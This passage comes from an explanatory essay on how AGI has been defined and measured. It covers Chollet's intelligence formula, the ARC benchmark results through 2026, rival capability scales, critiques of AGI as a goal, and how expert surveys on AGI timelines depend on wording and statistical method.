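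One reason is that the companies had no suitable existing test. Researchers measured AI with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers, and most benchmarks covered a single skill, such as recognising objects in photographs. A company also takes a risk when it commits to a test, because outsiders can then announce that it has failed, or that it has passed at an awkward moment. We can only guess whether OpenAI considered this risk in 2018.

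In a 2007 survey quoted in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Marcus Hutter and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg summarized about 70 definitions of intelligence in one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also turned the phrase into a formula, but it adds up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, so nobody can calculate the result.

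### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet thought AI researchers were wrong to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its skill at particular tasks, such as board games, with a person's. Skill is a reasonable sign of intelligence in people, because a person who plays chess well had to learn it and can probably learn other things too. The chess computer Deep Blue played well because its engineers had worked out how to make it do so, and its skill didn't show that it could learn. Chollet concluded that no single skill can demonstrate intelligence, unless it is the skill of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks.

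He also argued that developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in priors (knowledge it has before it starts to learn) or by supplying experience (examples and practice). OpenAI Five got most of its skill from about 45,000 years of experience.

Intelligence tests written for people do not solve the problem. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that could solve geometric puzzles of the kind found in such tests. But Evans knew what the puzzles looked like and had worked out how to solve them, so the program's success was mostly his own. Chollet wanted tests that neither the system nor its developers had seen. He called the ability to pass them "developer-aware generalization", and he distinguished several degrees of generalisation:

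| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its programmers have fully worked out | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game |
| Local | New examples of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations within one wide area of activity | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
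| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

In 2019, Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems were arguably capable of only local generalisation. He reserved the word "generality" for extreme generalisation over the tasks that people deal with. This answers LeCun's objection that human intelligence is specialised, because Chollet agreed that it was and made the human range of tasks the standard.

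### The formula

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. He made this exact using algorithmic complexity, a measure of information. The complexity *H(s)* of a piece of data *s* is the length of the shortest program that produces *s*. *H(s | x)* is the length of the shortest program that produces *s* given *x* as input. If *x* contains most of *s*, then *H(s | x)* is small.

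Suppose that *S* is the shortest program that does a certain task well enough. The system's priors are the share of *S* that it had before training:

*P = [H(S) − H(S | system at start)] ÷ H(S)*

Its experience is the useful new information that each step of training offered, added up over all the steps:

*E = Σ [H(S | system now) − H(S | system now, new data)] ÷ H(S)*

Every viewing of an example counts toward a learner's total, so a learner that needs to see the same example ten times adds ten, while one that learns from it the first time adds one.

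The last ingredient is generalisation difficulty, which measures how far the task goes beyond the training. Let *R* be the shortest program that gets the best possible results on the training examples. Then

*GD = H(S | R, system at start) ÷ H(S)*

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has *R* and the untrained system. Chollet illustrates it with a program that must label points on a line true or false. In training, the program learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, and the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one would have been right. The task has some generalisation difficulty because the shortest rule that fit the training data failed on a new point.

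The formula for intelligence puts these together:

*I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]*

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at a task, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. *C* is one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, *Pr(C)* is its probability, and the sum covers all such courses. A system that reaches the level only half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

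For example, two systems might both start with priors of 0.1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first needs experience of 0.3 to become good enough, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second has to see the same examples repeatedly, which brings its experience to 0.9 and its ratio to 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6. Both end with the same skill, but by Chollet's measure the first is two and a half times as intelligent. A third system, whose developers had built in the whole solution, would score zero because its generalisation difficulty would be zero.

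Nobody can apply the formula directly, because no program can compute the algorithmic complexity of every piece of data. Whoever uses it must also choose the values ω. Chollet wanted a target that would steer research away from skill gained through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data, and he did not claim that his definition was the only correct one.

### ARC

Chollet's test is a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker, human or machine, then gets a new first grid and must draw the second cell by cell. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells with ten colours. Test-takers get three attempts, and only an exactly correct answer counts.

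In one of the puzzles, the first grid of each example shows a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart. In the second grid, the red shape has moved towards the blue one until they touch. A single example could also fit a rule of moving the red shape a fixed number of cells, but comparing the examples rules this out.

Puzzles like this depend on basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes. Developmental psychologists think people are born with such ideas, and Chollet used only these so that people and machines would start with similar prior knowledge. He avoided language and pictures of real things. Each rule appeared in only one puzzle, which limited the experience anyone could gain, and he kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not solve them in advance.

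Chollet speculated that a machine as good at ARC as people are could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He warned that this might be completely wrong, because nobody had shown that success on ARC predicted success at anything else. The human evidence was also limited. Three people with high IQs had tried the puzzles, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. He also suggested testing learning with ordinary games, for instance by training a system on Dota 2 and measuring how much practice it needs to learn a related game. OpenAI Five would probably have done badly on such a test, given that it struggled with a larger pool of heroes.

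### How the scores moved

Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to make headway on ARC. Progress was slow for five years. During a 2024 contest run by the ARC Prize foundation, the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent (ARC Prize, 2024). Then in December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview model passed 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

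The foundation replaced the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with a harder set of the same kind, ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry in the 2025 competition solved 24.03 per cent of the new puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

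*(human's number of actions ÷ AI's number of actions)²*

with a maximum of 1. An AI that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 therefore gets 1 per cent, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing. People with no preparation had solved all 135 games. The best model at launch scored 0.37 per cent.

The scores in the table are percentages, mostly from the results that ARC Prize lists. Where ARC-AGI-3 has two scores, they come from different test setups.

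| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5 | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3-preview | Over 75 | – | – |
| 2025 | Best competition entry | – | 24.0 | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | – | 0.4 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 / 99.9 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 81.2 / 97.7 |
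| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | 70.3 / 100 |
| December 2026 | Best competition entries | – | 91.3 | 72.6 |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize thinks a real AGI should manage with the standard setup, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But people who take the test remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions humans are tested under.

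The Decoder reports that, with software written for particular games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the software was designed for and 0 on an unfamiliar one. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that it had raised Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent by adding a permanent memory and a supervising program that stepped in when the model got stuck in a loop. *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Chollet replied within hours that Nvidia had used only the public demonstration games, which is not the same as solving the benchmark.

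There is some evidence that developers have raised the models' skill through training on similar puzzles, rather than by making them better at learning. Chollet had tried to choose puzzles that would be hard to generate in bulk, but the 2025 winners made heavy use of artificial training data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and might have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with models that it had beaten easily on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. *PotARCin* (2026) looks for the same problem on ARC-AGI-1 by checking whether a model that has found a puzzle's rule can use it again in closely related problems.

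Practice alone is unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's results, though. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded. The median is a slightly easier standard than the one used at launch, the second-best of ten first-time players, but the games were still private and Astra had to work them out for itself.

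The achievement looks smaller by Chollet's formula than by the scores. ARC limits how much a system can learn about each puzzle during the test, but not the priors of a model trained on a large part of the internet. The formula does not include cost, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differs more than a thousandfold. Astra's best run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

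Chollet's speculation has come partly true. The models that do best on ARC can also learn many other tasks from a few examples. But they were good at many things before they solved ARC, and a model can do fairly well on ARC without being good at anything else. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a tiny model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. If the public and private puzzles are equally hard, that score would have comfortably won the previous year's competition, but nobody would call the model a step towards AGI. ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which is supposed to test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

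### Levels and stages

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, took a different approach. They proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which rates a system by performance and generality. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" AGI would match the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" AGI would outperform everybody. The lowest level, "emerging" AGI, is roughly as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. Narrow systems have their own scale, on which AlphaGo is a virtuoso.

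The scale improves on the Charter by specifying which humans the machine has to beat. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the scale rates what a system can do, not how it does it, and that physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required. Learning new skills is one of the tasks that count.

Even so, Morris and colleagues provided no list of tasks, so two people can apply the scale to the same model and disagree. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes to them the view that the models of 2023 were competent narrow AI and not AGI at any level. But they had also classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* reports that classification. Both classifications can be right, because chatbots were already competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays, but much weaker overall. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel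 also objected that the scale treats generality as either present or absent. They proposed five degrees of it, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

OpenAI's own scale became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff five stages on the way to AGI. They were chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as an educated person, agents that act on a user's behalf, "innovators" that help with inventions, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The last stage recalls the "hyper-effective company" of 2019. But the stages describe kinds of product more than amounts of ability, and OpenAI did not attach scores to them. They also need not arrive in order, since AI could help with inventions while agents still make basic mistakes.

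### An exam for machines

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides human thinking into ten abilities, following a theory from psychology that underlies most modern IQ tests, and gives each ability 10 points, so a score of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
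|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Anyone can run the test by giving a system the kinds of task that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Some are easy for people, such as knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. The test leaves out physical skills and specialised know-how with economic value, so a system could score 100 and still not satisfy the Charter. The ten equal weights are also hard to defend in detail. Hearing counts as much as reasoning, so a deaf professor would lose up to ten points and fall short of general intelligence by this measure.

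Adding up the scores also lets a system make up for a hopeless weakness with strengths elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that human abilities depend on one another, and that a person with an extreme deficit in one of them usually has trouble functioning. It therefore combines the ten scores using an adjustable exponent *p*. If *x* is each score as a fraction of its maximum, an average of this type is

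*[(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p)*

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* penalize uneven scores more. With *p* = ½, GPT-5 drops from 57 to 49 per cent and GPT-4 from 27 to 15. As *p* approaches zero, so do both scores, because each model scored zero on storing memories. The right exponent depends on what the system is for. A translation system can be useful without remembering yesterday's work, but a system doing an employee's job needs to remember it.

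Psychologists have had their own definition of general intelligence for over a century, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out, and AI researchers have mostly ignored it. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever explains this the general factor, or *g*. But *g* describes differences among people and doesn't provide a pass mark for a machine.

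*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers a newer framework, also based on a list of human mental abilities. It criticizes earlier benchmarks for leaving out parts of human thinking and seldom comparing machines with people properly. The remedy would be to test both on the same tasks, as ARC Prize did with its 500 volunteers.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of definitions and finds that those based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's can be so tight that it measures a talent for one type of puzzle. It also notes that a system could know more than an educated adult and still score near the bottom on ARC's unfamiliar problems. That was a fair description of results on ARC-AGI-3 in June 2026, but it was out of date by September.

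### The case against the goal

Some researchers think searching for a better definition is a mistake. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term makes it harder to choose good goals, and describe six traps.

The "illusion of consensus" is the impression that people who use the same word want the same thing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list definitions of AGI that differ a good deal. Gary Marcus once defined it as any intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to that of humans, while another definition they list requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A vague goal also encourages bad science, because no experiment can show that a project has failed to move toward it. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating the choice of goal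 as purely technical when it is also a political choice about what society needs.

The other traps concern how research gets its direction. In a "goal lottery", a goal wins through money or luck rather than merit. "Generality debt" builds up when developers put off deciding what a system is for, on the grounds that a general system will do everything. "Normalized exclusion" is the habit of leaving most disciplines and communities out of these decisions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather have many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. Pesenti had also wanted specific goals at Facebook in 2019.

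Chollet had already replied to this argument. He thought that clear goals and benchmarks were among the strongest drivers of scientific progress, and that AI had produced only narrow systems because only narrow goals were well defined. On this view, a vague goal needs a better definition. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the vagueness has caused unproductive debates, and their scoring system is meant to end them. Neither reply addresses the political objection, because even a precise test of AGI would not settle whether anyone should want to build a system that passes it.

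Supporters of the goal can also point to results. OpenAI said it was aiming at AGI, built ever larger models for that reason, and ended up with systems that many people find useful. This is good evidence that the goal is not scientifically unproductive, but it does not show that pursuing it was the best use of the money. AlphaFold came from a more specific goal and has also been very useful to biologists.

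### The definitions of 2019 and the machines of 2026

None of these schemes replaced the definitions of 2018 and 2019, so those definitions are still worth applying to the strongest systems of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

Breadth is no longer much of an obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that one model achieved record results in operating computers, programming, cybersecurity, science and professional work. This range is far wider than the "lot of tasks" Altman mentioned to Nadella.

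The models are highly skilled in some fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which covers attacks on software. As Faisal reports, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude, and OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. These proofs go beyond "world expert" level, since the world's experts had been stuck. Few other fields have tests as demanding as those in mathematics, so it is harder to say how the models compare with the best composers or diplomats.

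Autonomy is more doubtful. A model that plays ARC-AGI-3 works without instructions or help, which few people would have expected of a language model in 2019. But the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize says they do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". Alpöge's proof was joint work between a mathematician and a machine, so it is not evidence of autonomy either.

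These results provide no evidence about physical work, because all the tests take place on a screen. If the Charter's definition covers physical work, a model that can only operate a computer is at a serious disadvantage in meeting it.

Most of OpenAI's wording depends on the economic test, but none of the schemes in this section measures it. The closest thing is Brockman's estimate, in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, that new models had gone from doing about 20 per cent of a person's tasks to about 80 per cent. Even if this holds for all desk work, and "doing" a task means outperforming a person at it, the models would outperform people at more than half of all valuable work only if desk work made up more than 62.5 per cent of the total.

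The ability to learn new tasks has improved most since 2019, but only within limits. ARC results show that a model can work out an unfamiliar rule in a few steps, but not that it will remember the rule next week. Chollet's formula also leaves out memory between tasks, because he assumed for simplicity that a system starts each task afresh. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' 100-point scale, and any model with that zero can score at most 90 overall. In 2026, models still depend on saved notes or further training to retain what they learn.

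Taken together, these results give different answers for different definitions:

| Definition | Do the best systems of December 2026 meet it? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Unsettled | Share of valuable work, and whether physical work counts |
| Brockman to Congress, 2018 | Probably not | It includes starting companies |
| Brockman and Sutskever, 2019 | Unsettled, but closer than the Charter | The same share of work, with less autonomy required |
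| OpenAI's Microsoft announcement, 2019 | Probably, for fields that need no physical skill | World-expert results in some fields, few strict tests in others |
| Altman to Nadella, 2019 | Yes | "A lot of tasks" is a low bar |
| New York Times story, 2019 | No | The brain stores new memories and controls a body |
| DeepMind's mission and Hassabis's remarks, 2018 | Unsettled | No test for "solve intelligence" |
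| Fortune's description, 2020 | Unsettled | Learning is quick for small puzzles, unproven for whole jobs |

### Who says it has arrived

In February 2026 Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, or was very close to it. He then said he meant this as a "spiritual" statement, not a literal one. By August, according to 新智元, he was again giving a date, the end of 2026.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has claimed AGI at least three times, with a different standard each time. In March Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could start and run a company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang said, "I think we've achieved AGI." Gulf News' *Nvidia CEO says AI can now make real money* quotes him qualifying this, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." By that standard, an app that made a fortune and then vanished would be enough. In August he told investors that Nvidia could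 claim AGI "for many tasks", which comes close to defining it as narrow AI. In September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that "AGI has arrived", as Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports. Brockman, who in the spring had put himself at "70 to 80% there", called the release the start of the "AGI era".

ARC Prize, whose test Astra had just beaten, declined to join in. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Marcus thinks the idea that AGI is close rests on a confusion, and calls language models "deeply flawed imitators". He also signed *A Definition of AGI*, so unlike Huang, he has a published standard that others can use to check his denial.

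The meaning of "AGI" was never very firm, since Gubrud's definition and Wang and Goertzel's already differed before the companies adopted the term. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, nevertheless attributes the trouble to a drift in the technical term's meaning.

Much of the argument is therefore about words. Huang accepts that the odds of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia are "0%". He and the sceptics expect the same machine to succeed and fail at much the same things, but they disagree about whether to call it AGI. Likewise, the wording alone explains why the answer is yes under Altman's 2019 definition and no under the New York Times definition.

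Unlike the other rows in the table, the unsettled ones could change with better measurements. Researchers could measure what share of paid work AI does better than people, and how often it fails without supervision. Brockman and Marcus disagree about facts like these. Brockman expects that within a couple of years AI will be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though with uneven skill. Marcus says he has been hearing for a quarter of a century that the remaining problems would be solved "next year with a little bit more data". His doubts about larger networks have not held up well, but his definition always included reliability, which a score of 100 per cent on a set of games does not measure.

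## How the choice of definition moves forecasts

In 2019, forecasts of when AGI would arrive ranged from about ten years to never. People disagreed about how fast the technology would improve, but they were also predicting different events.

### Guesses from 2018 to 2020

*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reports that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Most saw the vote as a fun way to bond, and their estimates differed widely, but half bet that AGI would probably come within 15 years, or by about 2035. A New York Times story published in The Irish Times reported that most experts expected AGI to take "decades or even centuries", if it came at all, and that Altman admitted OpenAI might never get there. Oren Etzioni, who ran Seattle's Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said, "We are no closer to AGI than we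 have ever been."

These statements conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's staff probably had the Charter's "most economically valuable work" in mind, while the newspaper had defined AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Someone could reasonably expect AGI in 15 years under the first definition and in 50 under the second.

Martin Ford asked the 23 people he interviewed for *Architects of Intelligence* to name a year by which AGI would have at least a 50 per cent chance of existing. Eighteen answered, and all but two asked him to keep their answers anonymous. Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and Rodney Brooks the latest, 2200. The average was 2099, about half a century after the start of IBM's forecast of "2050 and beyond". The answers spanned 171 years even though Ford had chosen some of the best-informed people in the field. His interviewees had no common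 test of AGI, and Ford's own glossary defined it only as "a true thinking machine".

### What the surveys asked

Surveys avoid some of this confusion by asking everyone the same question, but researchers still have to choose which machine to describe. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker. They collected 170 responses in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

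In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues used a stricter definition, under which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists only when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061.

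The stricter definition may not be what pushed the date back, although Grace and her colleagues expected it to have that effect. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, put Müller and Bostrom's easier wording to a larger group of experts. The medians were 2061 for AI researchers and 2065 for roboticists, the same as or later than the date given under the stricter definition. Walsh had suspected that Müller and Bostrom's sample was unusually optimistic, since 72 of their 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were leading AI researchers. Respondents may also react to the general idea of human-level AI more than to the exact wording.

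The wording made a far bigger difference inside the 2016 survey. Grace and her colleagues asked a smaller group about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The two ideas are logically close. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so for any year *t*

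*P(full automation by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)*

The respondents' forecasts broke this rule, giving full automation a 50 per cent chance within 122 years, 77 years later than HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves, but the two groups came from the same population and can't both have been right.

The same thing happened in a much larger survey in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The 1,714 who forecast HLMI gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2047, and the 774 who forecast full automation gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2116. A newspaper could have reported either year as the experts' forecast for AGI.

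Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to estimate when four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last, which may have made them notice difficulties. "Occupations" may also bring physical work to mind more than "tasks" does. And some people may have imagined employers replacing their staff, although they were told in both questions to consider only whether automation would be feasible.

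The most useful survey from this period for OpenAI's definition is *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of all paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answers were 21.5 per cent at the time, 40 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. Respondents saw an even chance of reaching 90 per cent in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50.

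The forecast date for AGI therefore depends on how much human work AGI has to cover. If "most" in the Charter means more than half of all paid tasks, these respondents expected machines to reach that threshold between 2023 and 2028. They expected machines to reach 90 per cent in 2043 and 99 per cent in 2068, so their dates for thresholds that could all be called "most work" are spread over about 40 years. The comparison is imperfect because the Charter weighs work by economic value and requires machines to outperform people, whereas Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about automation and counted tasks.

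In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, published in January 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults a similar question, about machines that could perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent thought there was a 54 per cent chance of this happening by 2028. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) cites another 2019 survey, in which machine learning researchers gave 2060 as the median date for machines able to do almost all human tasks. The two questions were worded similarly, and the difference of more than 30 years came mostly from who answered.

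| Survey | Respondents | What machines must do | 50 per cent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170, many from an AGI conference | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Machine learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2016 | A subset of the same researchers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2138 |
| 2017 | AI researchers; roboticists | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061; 2065 |
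| 2018 | People at three AI conferences | 90 per cent of paid tasks | 2043 |
| 2018 | The same people | 99 per cent of paid tasks | 2068 |
| 2018 | 2,000 American adults | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median person | Before 2028 |
| 2019 | Machine learning researchers | Almost all human tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | Machine learning researchers | Every task; every occupation | 2060; 2164 |
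| 2023 | AI researchers | Every task; every occupation | 2047; 2116 |

The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the RAND research institute. Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

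### Asking for a year or a probability

Even with the same definition, the form of the question changes the forecast date. Grace and her colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible (the "fixed-probabilities" framing). They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" framing). A person with consistent beliefs would give answers that fit the same curve of probability over time under either framing.

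In practice the curves were very different. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023. People asked to name a year typically gave HLMI an even chance in 20 years. People asked to name a probability typically gave it only 30 per cent in 20 years and 50 per cent in 40. After processing the answers, Grace and her colleagues got 17 years from the first group and 34 from the second, so the date for an even chance was 2040 or 2057 depending on the form of the question. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, and the published date of 2047 comes from giving them equal weight.

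One possible explanation is that people take the numbers in a question as hints. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these are sensible dates and spread their probability over them and later dates. Someone given three percentages and asked for a date for each can put the dates close together.

The effect can be far larger for unfamiliar and unlikely events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a question about human extinction by 2100 whose median answer changed by a factor of 750,000. The median was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, and about one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

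The researchers' calculations also affect the date. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve *F* to each person's three answers and averaged the curves:

*F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n*

The reported date is the year when *F(t)* reaches 50 per cent. This works well when people broadly agree, but Adamczewski found that opinions on the full automation of labour were polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large group put the probability near zero and another near one.

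Suppose 51 out of 100 respondents are certain of full automation by 2080, and the other 49 are certain that it will not happen before 2300. Their average probability passes 50 per cent by 2080. If two of the 51 switch to the other view, it doesn't reach 50 per cent before 2300. The published date of 2116 is similarly sensitive to a few respondents' answers, and it may not be close to what either camp believes. With the same averaging, full automation does not reach an 80 per cent chance until 2843.

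Adamczewski preferred to merge the answers about tasks and occupations and use the median respondent instead of the average. This gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. He is unsure that the median is better, and merging the two questions assumes that they are about the same event, although the respondents apparently did not think so. He also found that the HLMI date had received far more coverage than the later date for full automation.

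### One forecaster, several dates

An invented example separates the effect of definitions from the effect of beliefs. Imagine a forecaster with settled views about three abilities. She thinks that machines have an even chance of outperforming people at desk work by 2032, of learning unfamiliar jobs without help by 2038, and of outperforming people at physical work by 2045. Her full forecast looks like this:

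| By | Desk work | Unaided learning | Physical work | All three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 2038 | 75% | 50% | 30% | 11% |
| 2045 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 31.5% |
| 2055 | 95% | 85% | 75% | 61% |

If a journalist asks her about AGI in the Charter's sense, and she counts desk work as "most" of the economy, she answers 2032. If the journalist uses Wang and Goertzel's definition, which is based on the potential to learn, she answers 2038.

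HLMI requires all three abilities, and so does the New York Times definition. It might seem that the date should then be 2045, when she expects the last of them. But an even chance of physical work by 2045 is not an even chance of everything by 2045, because one of the other abilities might be late. If the three are independent, the chance of having them all is the product of the separate chances, which for 2045 is

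*0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315*

The product of the three probabilities reaches 50 per cent in about 2051. If the abilities tend to arrive together, for instance because one breakthrough would produce all three, the date moves closer to 2045 but cannot fall before it.

She has therefore given dates from 2032 to 2051 without changing her mind about anything. If she gave the 2032 date in January and the 2051 date in June, readers would think she had become 19 years more pessimistic. Even the Charter's definition alone allows more than one date. If desk work turned out to be too small a share of valuable work, machines would also need to do some physical work, and her date would fall between 2032 and 2045.

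### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events and earn points for accuracy, tried to fix the problem by writing exact criteria. In January 2020 it opened a question that it first called *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* One unified system had to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

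- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person by talking to it, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize
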